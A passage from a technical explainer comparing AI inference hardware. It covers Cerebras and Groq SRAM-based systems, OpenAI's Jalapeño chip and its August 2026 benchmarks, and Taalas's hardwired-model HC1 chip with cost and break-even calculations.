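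The disadvantage is that activations must travel repeatedly to the other rack and back for every token. Patel and colleagues warn that this traffic can become the bottleneck. Operators can keep both racks busy by splitting the batch, so that the GPUs work on one part while the LPUs work on another, but the activations for each user's token still have to make every trip.

A mixed system is also less flexible than one built only from GPUs. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) notes that buyers of a mixed system fix the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when they place the order, while an operator with only GPUs can reassign them between the two tasks. The best ratio has already shifted at least twice. Reasoning models increased the share of decode, and then agents that reuse cached text reduced the amount of prefill.

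The SN40L, an inference chip made by SambaNova, combines three kinds of memory. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* describes it as having SRAM in front of HBM, with a large pool of DDR, the ordinary memory used in servers, behind both. This lets an operator keep many models loaded at once. But a model too large for the SRAM has to be read from HBM, so the SN40L can't give it the bandwidth that Groq and Cerebras offer.

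### How many wafers a large model needs

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least 12 wafers. The table repeats the calculation for other precisions and chips, excluding the KV cache.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the model | WSE-3 wafers | Groq 3 LPX racks | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
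| 4 | 500 GB | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 46 | 16 | 7 |

In practice the number of wafers is higher. Cerebras keeps all the experts of a layer on the same wafer, so it can't fill every wafer completely, and it also needs room for caches. According to VentureBeat, Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits, on about 20 wafers.

Long texts and many users quickly increase the memory needed. Davies and colleagues calculated that one request with 64,000 tokens of text needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache in Llama 3 405B. The caches for 32 such users need 504 gigabytes, or 12 wafers, while the model's parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would fit on 10. Newer models have much smaller caches, but users also send longer texts. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens.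 Almost half of the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate that a context of a million tokens requires at least 20 wafers, and that serving 256 requests at a time would take about 40, which would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt. In their earlier article, they calculated that the price of 24 Cerebras systems would buy five racks of GB300 GPUs. The five racks hold about 100 terabytes of data, compared with about one terabyte for the 24 wafers. The extra room for caches lets the GPUs serve far more users at once, though each more slowly. Using their own model, Davies and colleagues also found that conventional memory gives more throughput per dollar and per watt than SRAM. Their employer sells GPUs with conventional memory, but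 it also paid billions for Groq's technology five months later.

### Getting data off the wafer

When SRAM runs short, the WSE-3 can't fetch part of the model from external memory at a useful speed, because only 150 gigabytes per second can enter or leave the wafer. At that rate, fetching the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take 3.3 seconds. Fetching one 15.75-gigabyte cache would take about a tenth of a second, long enough to write 100 tokens at the speeds Cerebras reaches. A single Groq 3 LPU, a far smaller chip, has about eight times the external bandwidth.

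The cause is how Cerebras makes the wafer. The 84 blocks have to be identical for their wires to meet at the borders. If Cerebras added communication circuits to the edge blocks, it would have to add them to the inner blocks too, where they would take up space but couldn't connect to anything outside the wafer.

Cerebras therefore splits large models into a pipeline. The first wafer holds the first few layers, the second wafer the next few, and so on. Only activations cross between wafers, and they amount to some kilobytes per token, so the low bandwidth hardly matters. However, each transfer adds a delay to the time per token, because every token has to pass through all the wafers in turn.

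A pipeline also needs more requests at once, which weakens the wafer's advantage of running well with small batches. A token occupies only one wafer at a time, so keeping 20 wafers busy takes at least 20 requests in progress, each with its own cache in SRAM. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model or more users but doesn't make any single answer faster.

Better manufacturing won't solve the shortage soon. The first Cerebras wafer had 18 gigabytes of SRAM and the second had 40. The third had only 44, even though its newer process fitted about 50% more logic transistors on the wafer. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells have practically stopped shrinking. Cerebras now uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and the cells are just as large in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process. To fit more SRAM on a wafer, Cerebras would have to give up cores.

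### Measured speeds and company figures

Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware at 981 output tokens per second on 6 May 2026. Cerebras (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median provider. With a 10,000-token prompt, the complete response, including reasoning and a 500-token answer, took 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service. The measurement was independent but made on a private connection, so it may not show how the system performs under heavy traffic.

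At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about a millisecond. Each run through the model took longer than that, because Cerebras used speculative decoding, which produced more than one token per run on average. Twenty transfers of 5 microseconds therefore account for less than a tenth of a run. Most of the time must be spent on the wafers themselves, probably on arithmetic and exchanges between cores.

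Artificial Analysis also tested the Groq 3 LPX in NVIDIA's data centre, using Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model with 31 billion parameters. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer input did not slow it down. At 16 bits per parameter, the rack could read the whole model in 1.6 microseconds, but each token took about 290 microseconds. NVIDIA's own test with coding questions gave a higher median of 4,767 tokens per second. NVIDIA did not publish the rack's throughput at these speeds, so its cost per token is hard to estimate.

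The two independent results are not a fair comparison of the chips because they use different models. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, about as many as Gemma, but the hardware has to store 30 times as many and send each token to the right experts. NVIDIA has published only a projection for a 2-trillion-parameter model running on LPX and Rubin racks together.

Cerebras announced its next system, the CS-4, on 18 August 2026. It contains three wafers of the same design as before, which now run at twice the clock speed. Cerebras (2026) gives these figures:

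| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Shortest delay between wafers | 5 µs | 2 µs |

The published speeds for the CS-4 are company figures or estimates. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* repeats the company's claim of more than 1,000 tokens per second for models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Xie and colleagues expect nearly 4,000 on the strongest models. Their estimate looks optimistic, because they also put the older CS-3 at 2,000 on such models. That is about twice the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 and well above the 750 Cerebras gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

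Cerebras also claims that the CS-4 has up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. Xie and colleagues see at best a slight improvement, since the wafers need almost twice the power to run twice as fast. A tenfold gain would have to come mostly from other changes, such as moving prefill to other companies' chips, which the CS-4 makes easier.

### Does the advantage last when models outgrow the chip?

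Thompson argues that Cerebras's speed is remarkable as long as everything fits in on-chip memory. He thinks the chips no longer make much sense once a larger model or, more likely, a larger KV cache needs more room, especially at their price. Cerebras disagrees. Writing for the company in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) says its pipeline of wafers "scales smoothly with model size". Cerebras's *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) attributes this to keeping the heavy traffic between cores and experts within each wafer, while mainly activations move between wafers.

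The test of Kimi K2.6 supports Cerebras on speed. The model is more than ten times too large for one wafer, yet it ran several times faster on Cerebras than on any GPU service in the comparison. However, the delays between wafers add up as models grow. Cerebras says the CS-4 can support models with more than 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 50 trillion parameters would fill 569 wafers, and even at 2 microseconds per transfer, a token would spend 1.1 milliseconds travelling between them. Without speculative decoding, this delay alone would limit the speed to about 880 tokens per second. The wafers would fill 190 racks and draw roughly 25 megawatts.

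Thompson's point about caches is harder to answer, because pipelining doesn't reduce the memory each user needs. Wang told VentureBeat that while Cerebras serves Kimi K2.6, it can't also offer six other large models. The company's own plans also suggest that memory is a constraint. It plans to stack conventional memory on top of the wafer in a later system, the CS-6, and expects this to make the equipment for a given model about ten times smaller. NVIDIA also plans stacked memory for a future Groq chip. Stacking is unproven at the size of a whole wafer, where heat and warping make it much harder to bond two layers of silicon.

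## Can one inference chip be both fast and cheap to run?

Cerebras and Groq achieve high speeds by giving up memory capacity, which makes large models and long texts expensive to serve. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, instead keeps the model in HBM, as a GPU does, but its designers tried to remove the delays that stop GPUs from using their full memory bandwidth. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with its partner Broadcom and said the goal was to match the throughput of leading AI chips while coming closer to the speed of the fastest specialised systems.

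### Memory, cores and network

TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process. The chip uses HBM4, a new generation of memory that NVIDIA's Rubin GPU also uses. The table combines specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* with figures for Rubin from NVIDIA and from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

| | Jalapeño | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
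| 4-bit operations per second | 13,400 trillion | 35,000 trillion |
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 22 GB/s | 8–11 GB/s |
| Best batch size for a dense 4-bit model | about 220 | about 460 |

Rubin is the more powerful chip, but Jalapeño has at least twice as much bandwidth per watt. The last row shows b*, calculated with the formula from the section on GPUs. Jalapeño has less arithmetic capacity relative to its bandwidth, so it needs only about half as many requests in a batch to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

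On a GPU, any core can read any part of the HBM, but each read passes through a shared memory system that adds delay, which matters most with small batches. Jalapeño divides its cores into 64 groups, each with fast access to its own slice of the HBM, about 3.4 gigabytes. Software assigns each part of the model and the KV cache to a slice in advance, so most data is already next to the cores that will use it. A dedicated network combines the cores' partial results after a matrix multiplication, and a slower general-purpose network carries all other traffic.

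Groq's compiler fixes the time of every operation, whereas the cores in OpenAI's Jalapeño request data before they need it and can work on other instructions if it arrives late. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that this is less predictable than having software schedule each transfer, because the hardware has to anticipate what it will need. OpenAI relies on its coding tool, Codex, to search for kernels that request data at the right moments. OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of GPT-OSS-120B, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by its engineers.

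A rack holds 128 Jalapeño chips, and each can send 600 gigabytes per second to the others, which suits the frequent exchanges needed when several chips share one matrix. OpenAI can also link 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip, which suits traffic between experts. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would fit on three Jalapeño chips, compared with at least 12 Cerebras wafers. OpenAI therefore spreads such a model over more chips mainly to gain speed and make room for caches.

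### The same chips for prefill and decode

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and NVIDIA's combination of Rubin and Groq racks uses different hardware for each phase. OpenAI runs both phases on the same Jalapeño chips, and plans to run the small drafting model for speculative decoding on them too.

Using separate groups of chips for prefill and decode can waste capacity because the balance between the phases keeps changing. Suppose an operator has 40 chips for prefill and 60 for decode, and requests shift to needing 30% of their computing time for prefill and 70% for decode. The 60 decode chips can then keep up with only about 26 prefill chips, so the other 14 sit idle while users wait. If all 100 chips could do both, the operator would lose no capacity. Separate groups also have to send each request's KV cache from one chip to another, which takes longer as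 texts get longer.

Using the same chips for prefill and decode also wastes some capacity, because memory bandwidth is partly unused during prefill and arithmetic circuits are partly unused during decode. Jalapeño reduces the waste by switching off circuits that the current phase doesn't need. Shan and colleagues point out that NVIDIA and AMD GPUs gain a lot from running the two phases on separate chips, and that separation can still be better where demand is large and steady.

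### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues put it at about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI started hiring the team. Both counts end in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the nine months began with the first code describing the chip's circuits. By then, OpenAI already had a concept for the architecture, which dates from late 2024.

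Sixteen months is still very fast for such a chip, and OpenAI gives AI part of the credit. For example, its models helped shrink the matrix units by about 10%, which left room for more computing power. This is evidence that AI improved the design, but it doesn't show how many months AI saved. OpenAI also had an experienced partner, Broadcom, which turned the design into a chip that a factory could make.

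### The August 2026 benchmark

OpenAI published its first detailed results for Jalapeño on 25 August 2026. It used InferenceX to test three open-weight models, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It mainly compared Jalapeño with GB200 and GB300 GPUs running the same models, without speculative decoding on either side. To compare chips of different sizes, OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. In each table cell, the figure for Jalapeño comes first.

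| | GPT-OSS-120B, against GB200 | DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | Kimi K2.5, against GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed per user (tokens/s) | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |
| Shortest time for a whole request | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |
| Peak throughput per kilowatt (tokens/s) | 85,448 / 44,960 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 18,195 / 11,862 |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the GPU's highest speed (tokens/s) | 22,935 / 427 | 12,258 / 118 | 6,744 / 120 |

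The throughput figures include input tokens. At peak throughput, Jalapeño's advantage per kilowatt is 1.5 to 1.9 times. Its advantage in the highest speed per user is larger, at 2.7 to 4.1 times.

The most dramatic result is in the last row, where both chips run DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens per second per user and Jalapeño has 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. But that is the fastest the GB300 could go in this test, and at that speed its throughput is only a hundredth of its peak. The figures fit a single request running alone on eight GPUs, a setup no operator concerned about cost would use. Such a request involves about 9,200 tokens and takes 6 seconds, which comes to about 137 tokens per second per kilowatt, close to the 118 that OpenAI gives.

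Jalapeño has the same weakness at its highest speed, where it too serves only one request at a time. OpenAI did not publish the throughput at that speed, but the time per request allows a rough estimate. If the request ran on eight chips, the throughput would be about 1,000 tokens per second per kilowatt, a twentieth of the peak. With 32 chips, which OpenAI has also tested, the throughput would be about 250.

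On DeepSeek, Jalapeño still delivers 62% of its peak throughput when each user gets 169 tokens per second. That is slightly more per kilowatt than the GB300 delivers at its own peak, when each user gets a much lower speed. Jalapeño is therefore both fast and cheap to run compared with this GPU, at least up to 169 tokens per second per user. On the other two models, Jalapeño's throughput falls further when it matches the GPU's highest speed, to 27% of its peak for GPT-OSS-120B and 37% for Kimi K2.5.

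Even Jalapeño's highest speeds are far below what its memory would allow. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Eight Jalapeño chips could read those in 0.13 milliseconds, but each token took 1.44 milliseconds. As on GPUs, most of the remaining time probably goes to exchanges between chips and other fixed delays, though these delays are shorter on Jalapeño. Its speed of about 690 tokens per second is still not far from the 981 that Cerebras reached, with speculative decoding, on the closely related Kimi K2.6.

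### How reliable are the results?

OpenAI ran the tests and supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. They confirmed that the models scored about as well on school mathematics problems as they do on NVIDIA chips, so OpenAI did not gain the speed by making the models less accurate.

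The test is also easier than much of the work OpenAI's chips will have to do. Each request had one prompt of moderate length and one answer, so the test did not measure how well the system stores and finds cached text for many agents at once. SemiAnalysis had no Jalapeño results from its coding-agent test. The three models tested were not the largest open-weight models available in August. OpenAI says the chip's advantage is greater on OpenAI's frontier models, but it has not published those measurements.

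Dividing throughput by rated chip power ignores the power used by the rest of the system. The 128 chips in a rack are rated at 90 kilowatts in total, but Shan and colleagues estimate that the rack and its host computers draw about 160 kilowatts. GPU racks have overheads too. SemiAnalysis included all of this power when it compared throughput per megawatt, and Jalapeño still beat the GB200 and GB300 at almost every speed, even though the GPUs used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not.

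Speculative decoding narrows the gap between Jalapeño and the GB300. ServeTheHome reports another comparison from OpenAI's presentation, in which only the GB300 used the technique. For DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's advantage fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in peak throughput per kilowatt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in time per request.

### Jalapeño against Rubin

Shan and colleagues consider it somewhat unfair to compare Jalapeño with the GB200 and GB300, because these GPUs use an older generation of memory. Rubin uses HBM4, went to the factory a month before Jalapeño, and was already starting to reach customers in August 2026. They cite a result in which a rack of Rubin GPUs delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack, far more than Jalapeño's advantage at peak throughput.

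That figure also depends heavily on speed. It comes from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), which analyses tests of DeepSeek R1 by the cloud company CoreWeave. The introduction gives 5.4 times as Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB200, but the detailed comparison gives it as the advantage over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user. The GB300 can barely reach that speed, and the GB200 can't reach it at all.

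| Speed per user | Rubin's throughput per megawatt, relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens/s | about 2 times |
| About 200 tokens/s | about 4 times |
| 300 tokens/s | 5.4 times |

CoreWeave advertised that the Rubin rack had an advantage of up to 10 times over the GB200, but it used GB200 results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. It tested an early sample of the Rubin rack, and SemiAnalysis did not verify the results.

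Using the same CoreWeave data, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost the same number per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in these tests, but Jalapeño did not. The researchers expect adding it to cut Jalapeño's cost per token to between a third and a fifth of its current level.

The gain could turn out smaller. Speculative decoding saves time on GPUs partly because the fixed delays occur once for several tokens instead of once for each, and Jalapeño's delays are already shorter. Rubin's software was also at an early stage. At low speeds, where Rubin has about twice the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, Jalapeño's lead over Rubin is probably small and may not exist.

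The cost comparison depends on prices as well as engineering. A company that buys GPUs pays NVIDIA's high profit margin, while OpenAI pays Broadcom a lower one. Some of Jalapeño's advantage per dollar would disappear if NVIDIA cut its prices. Jalapeño would keep its advantage per unit of power, and Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money.

### From test samples to data centres

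OpenAI planned to begin using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, but by early December it had not announced that it had. Shan and colleagues expected production to grow gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving near the end of that year. That would be more than three years after OpenAI began hiring the team, and newer GPUs may be on sale by then. OpenAI is also working on a second generation of the chip.

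Data centres could cause further delay. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reported in September that Broadcom could ship significantly more AI chips, but that its chief executive, Hock Tan, wondered whether customers would install them on time. Tan was speaking about Broadcom's customers in general.

Other companies can't buy Jalapeño for now, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reported that OpenAI has not ruled out selling it later. OpenAI will keep buying NVIDIA's chips, which it needs for training. TechInsights expects OpenAI to move new or heavily used models to Jalapeño and leave many older ones on their current hardware, because business customers often build their software around a particular model.

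### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Etched

Google and Amazon have been making AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, but they had to design the TPU and Trainium for training as well as inference. The versions on sale in August 2026 used HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and had less memory bandwidth per chip than Jalapeño.

Their hardware also works best with large matrices. Both chips multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock tick. Jalapeño has such grids too, but Shan and colleagues report that its grids can handle smaller matrices efficiently. For a matrix 300 columns wide, a grid with 256 columns needs two passes and leaves 41% of its capacity unused. A grid with 64 columns needs five passes but leaves only 6% unused. Large grids can also require large batches to stay busy, which makes high speed per user more expensive.

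Ibarra and colleagues report that the TPU and Trainium have much shorter delays between chips than NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300. Erdil's formula implies that shorter delays raise the maximum speed per user more than extra bandwidth does. Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño beat every Google chip they had been able to test. InferenceX does not cover Trainium, so no comparable figures exist for it.

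InferenceX does not cover Microsoft's Maia chips either. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft's programme has made little progress despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's, and they take this as a sign that avoiding NVIDIA's margin isn't enough to make an in-house chip succeed. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy Jalapeño in the data centres of Microsoft and other companies.

The startup Etched has specialised further, with a chip that runs only transformers. Nearly all current language models are neural networks of this type, with layers made up of the attention and feed-forward parts described earlier. An operator can switch from one transformer to another, which is impossible with a hardwired chip. But if developers moved to a different type of network, Etched's customers would need different hardware to run it. Like the TPU, the chip has very large systolic arrays, so Shan and colleagues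 expect it to need large batches or matrices of the right size.

Investors valued Etched at $21 billion in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). A Russian news report from the same month described its chips as already in use in a trading firm's data centre (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Стартап Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд*). So Etched is ahead of OpenAI in delivering chips for regular use, but it has no InferenceX results to show how fast they are or how cheap they are to run.

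## What happens when one model is built permanently into a chip?

Etched's chip can run any transformer. Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, announced a more specialised chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It can run only Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released 19 months earlier. Taalas says it chose the model because it is small and openly available. heise online describes the chip as a technology demonstrator.

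### Parameters in the wiring

A factory builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wires connecting them on top. It prints each layer by shining light through a photomask, which works like a stencil. In the HC1, the pattern on the masks determines the value of each parameter. Engineers call this mask ROM (read-only memory), and its contents can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory.

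Mask ROM takes up very little space. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit parameter and do the multiplication that goes with it. SRAM normally needs six transistors for each bit, so storing 8 billion four-bit parameters would take 192 billion transistors, compared with 53 billion on the whole HC1 chip.

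Taalas keeps the method secret but says it is fully digital. One possible method relies on the fact that a four-bit parameter has only 16 possible values, so multiplying a given activation by it can give only 16 results. A circuit could calculate all 16 once and share them among the thousands of parameters that use the same activation. Each parameter would then need only a connection to the right result.

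The HC1 therefore never has to fetch parameters. It still needs some SRAM for the KV cache, because ROM can't store data that changes.

Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens per second for one user on the HC1 in its own laboratory, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. It also put a chatbot online so that anyone could try the chip. On the same model, Cerebras reaches about 2,000 tokens per second and Groq about 600. At the HC1's speed, each token takes 59 microseconds. That is less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers, which is shorter than a single exchange between two H100 GPUs.

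TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, which is several years old. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is almost as large as the factory's equipment can print in one piece. A card draws about 200 watts, according to Bajic, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts.

### How cheap is it?

Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the state of the art and uses a tenth of the power. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor for the company, gives a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens. A card running continuously would write 61 million tokens an hour, so at that rate the card and its running costs would come to 46 cents an hour, including about 2 cents for electricity. This is plausible for a card that needs no HBM or liquid cooling.

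The advantage is much smaller for work that doesn't need high speed per user. An H100 could generate up to 125,000 tokens per second with this model in a very large batch, according to the equations for a single GPU, at a cost of $0.0044 per million tokens. KV caches and other overheads keep real servers well below that limit. At a third of that speed, the GPU would cost $0.013 per million tokens, less than twice the figure for the HC1. This comparison assumes that an HC1 card can produce at most 17,000 tokens per second across all users. Taalas's announcement gives only the speed per user, so the total could be higher.

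In 2024, Taalas described a path to a 1,000-fold improvement in the cost of AI (EDACafe, 2024). By the company's own figures, its first chip is still far short of that.

### Quality, context and adapters

Taalas stored some parameters in 3 bits and others in 6 to fit the model on one chip. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPUs, and The Weekly Kaitchup says the quantisation "clearly impacts model quality", but neither gives test scores.

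*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) provides the closest available measurements, from tests of the same model in formats for ordinary computers. The table compares the 16-bit original with the smallest and largest of three versions that use roughly 3 bits per parameter.

| Score (%) | 16 bits | About 3 bits, smallest | About 3 bits, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
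| Following instructions (IFEval) | 78.9 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.5 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 71.9 | 73.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.8 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Average | 69.5 | 65.5 | 68.8 |

Accuracy falls most in mathematics, probably because one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. The smallest version gets 32% of the problems wrong, compared with 22% for the original. The HC1 uses a different format, so its loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller.

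Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its second generation, the HC2, which may solve most of the problem. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found that a 4-bit version of a newer model matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, though that version used a different 4-bit format from the one Taalas plans to use.

Short context is harder to fix. If the HC1 had 500 megabytes of SRAM, as much as a Groq 3 LPU, it could hold the KV cache for about 3,800 tokens using two-byte numbers, or twice as many using one-byte numbers. The chip probably has less SRAM than that, because the ROM takes up much of its area. On a GPU, the same model can handle 128,000 tokens.

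The small sets of extra parameters that users can attach are called low-rank adapters, and the chip keeps them in SRAM. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer calculates with

W + B·A

where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W has 16.8 million parameters, while A and B together have 131,000, less than 1% as many. This is often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but it can't turn an 8-billion-parameter model into a much stronger one. Adapters also take SRAM away from the KV cache.

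### How long must the model stay useful?

Taalas has to change only two layers of metal to put a new model on its chip, and it says it can produce working cards two months after receiving the model's parameters. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as having Taalas make a customised chip in reasonable volumes. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the customised chips would cost about $10 million.

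When the model is out of date, the owner of a hardwired card has to buy another card, so the old one must earn back its own price as well as its share of the design cost while people still want its model. If the design costs F, each card costs c to make and install, and each card earns m per year after running costs, then over T years the operator breaks even at

number of cards = F / (m·T − c)

Suppose a chip costs $10 million to design and each card costs $3,000. If the operator sells a tenth of the tokens a card could generate, at the 10 cents per million that Cerebras charged for Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026, each card earns about $5,000 a year after electricity.

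| Time the card earns money | Surplus per card before design cost | Cards needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −$500 | impossible |
| 10 months | $1,167 | 8,600 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 years | $7,000 | 1,430 |
| 3 years | $12,000 | 830 |

If a model stays useful for three years instead of one, the number of cards needed to break even falls to a sixth. Manufacturing takes two months, so if people want the model for one year from its release, a card can earn revenue for only ten months, and the break-even number rises from 5,000 to 8,600.

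The design cost hardly matters for very large orders. The Next Platform imagines customers ordering a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. Spread over 300,000 cards, a $10 million design adds $33 to each, so the main question is whether the model stays in use long enough to pay for the card itself, which takes about seven months in this example. But even at a tenth of their capacity, 300,000 cards would generate about 16,000 trillion tokens a year, and few small models are likely to have that much demand.

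The result also depends on price. If competition halved the income per card, a card with a one-year life would no longer earn back its cost, but with a three-year life the operator could still break even at about 2,200 cards.

Opinions differ on how long models last. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to the models they know. The essay *AI baked into silicon* says that new frontier models appear about every six months, and concludes that hardwired chips make sense for consumer products but not for frontier models. Both could be right about different uses. A business that uses a model to sort messages may have no reason to replace it, while a programmer using a coding agent usually wants the strongest one available. Llama 3.1 8B was never a frontier model, yet companies were still selling access to it 19 months after its release.

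### Can a frontier model fit?

Taalas expects each HC2 chip to hold 20 billion parameters. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, would need 34 chips, and a trillion-parameter model would need 50. The chips would form a pipeline, like Cerebras's wafers, so the ordinary connections inside a server would be enough to link them.

In a simulation by Taalas, such a system ran DeepSeek R1 at about 12,000 tokens per second per user, at a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. That speed looks optimistic because, without speculative decoding, each token would have only 83 microseconds to pass through 34 chips. Each chip would have about 2.5 microseconds to do its computation and send the result to the next chip, while a transfer between Cerebras's newest wafers alone takes at least 2 microseconds.

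Large models are also harder to make economical. Each of the 34 chips holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own two masks. Because DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, most of the silicon would be idle unless many users shared the system.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that the masks for GPT-OSS-120B would cost at least $6 billion if engineers put the parameters in the transistor layers in a straightforward way. The paper instead proposes storing the parameters in the paths of the metal wires, which makes the design 15 times as dense. All the chips can then share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. This reduces the cost of masks by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. Using $54 million as the design cost in the calculation above would make every break-even number more than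 five times as high.

Other academic designs aim at smaller models. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes cartridges for consumer devices, each containing one model, like the game cartridges of the 1980s. It replaces general-purpose multipliers with circuits that each multiply by one fixed number. To multiply a binary number by 6, for example, a circuit can shift it left by two places to get 4 times the number, shift the original left by one place to get 2 times the number, and add the results. In this design, the change reduces the area of each multiply-add unit by a factor of 4.85.

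Models with simpler parameters would save even more space. Some developers train models in which every parameter is −1, 0 or +1, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each number. *Ankhdjet* (2026) presents free software that turns such a model into a chip layout for an old 130-nanometre process. The layout passed the checks that engineers run before manufacture, but the results come only from these checks and simulations, not from a finished chip. *Ankhdjet* cites a 2-billion-parameter model of this type whose developers report quality comparable to ordinary models of its size. It is not yet clear whether the same holds for much larger models.

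### Taalas becomes part of AMD

In February 2026, Taalas said a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform would reach its laboratory in the spring, and it would deploy a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. Neither appears to have launched by early December.

AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions, according to AMD's quarterly report (cited in 박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Taalas had spent $30 million on its first product. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD is paying partly for the two-month process of turning a model into a chip, at a time when AI tools are making it much cheaper to start a chip design.

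AMD (2026) says it will add the technology to its AI chip plans and build systems that combine it with AMD GPUs. The company does not mention HC2 or any particular model, so it may not sell fully hardwired chips.

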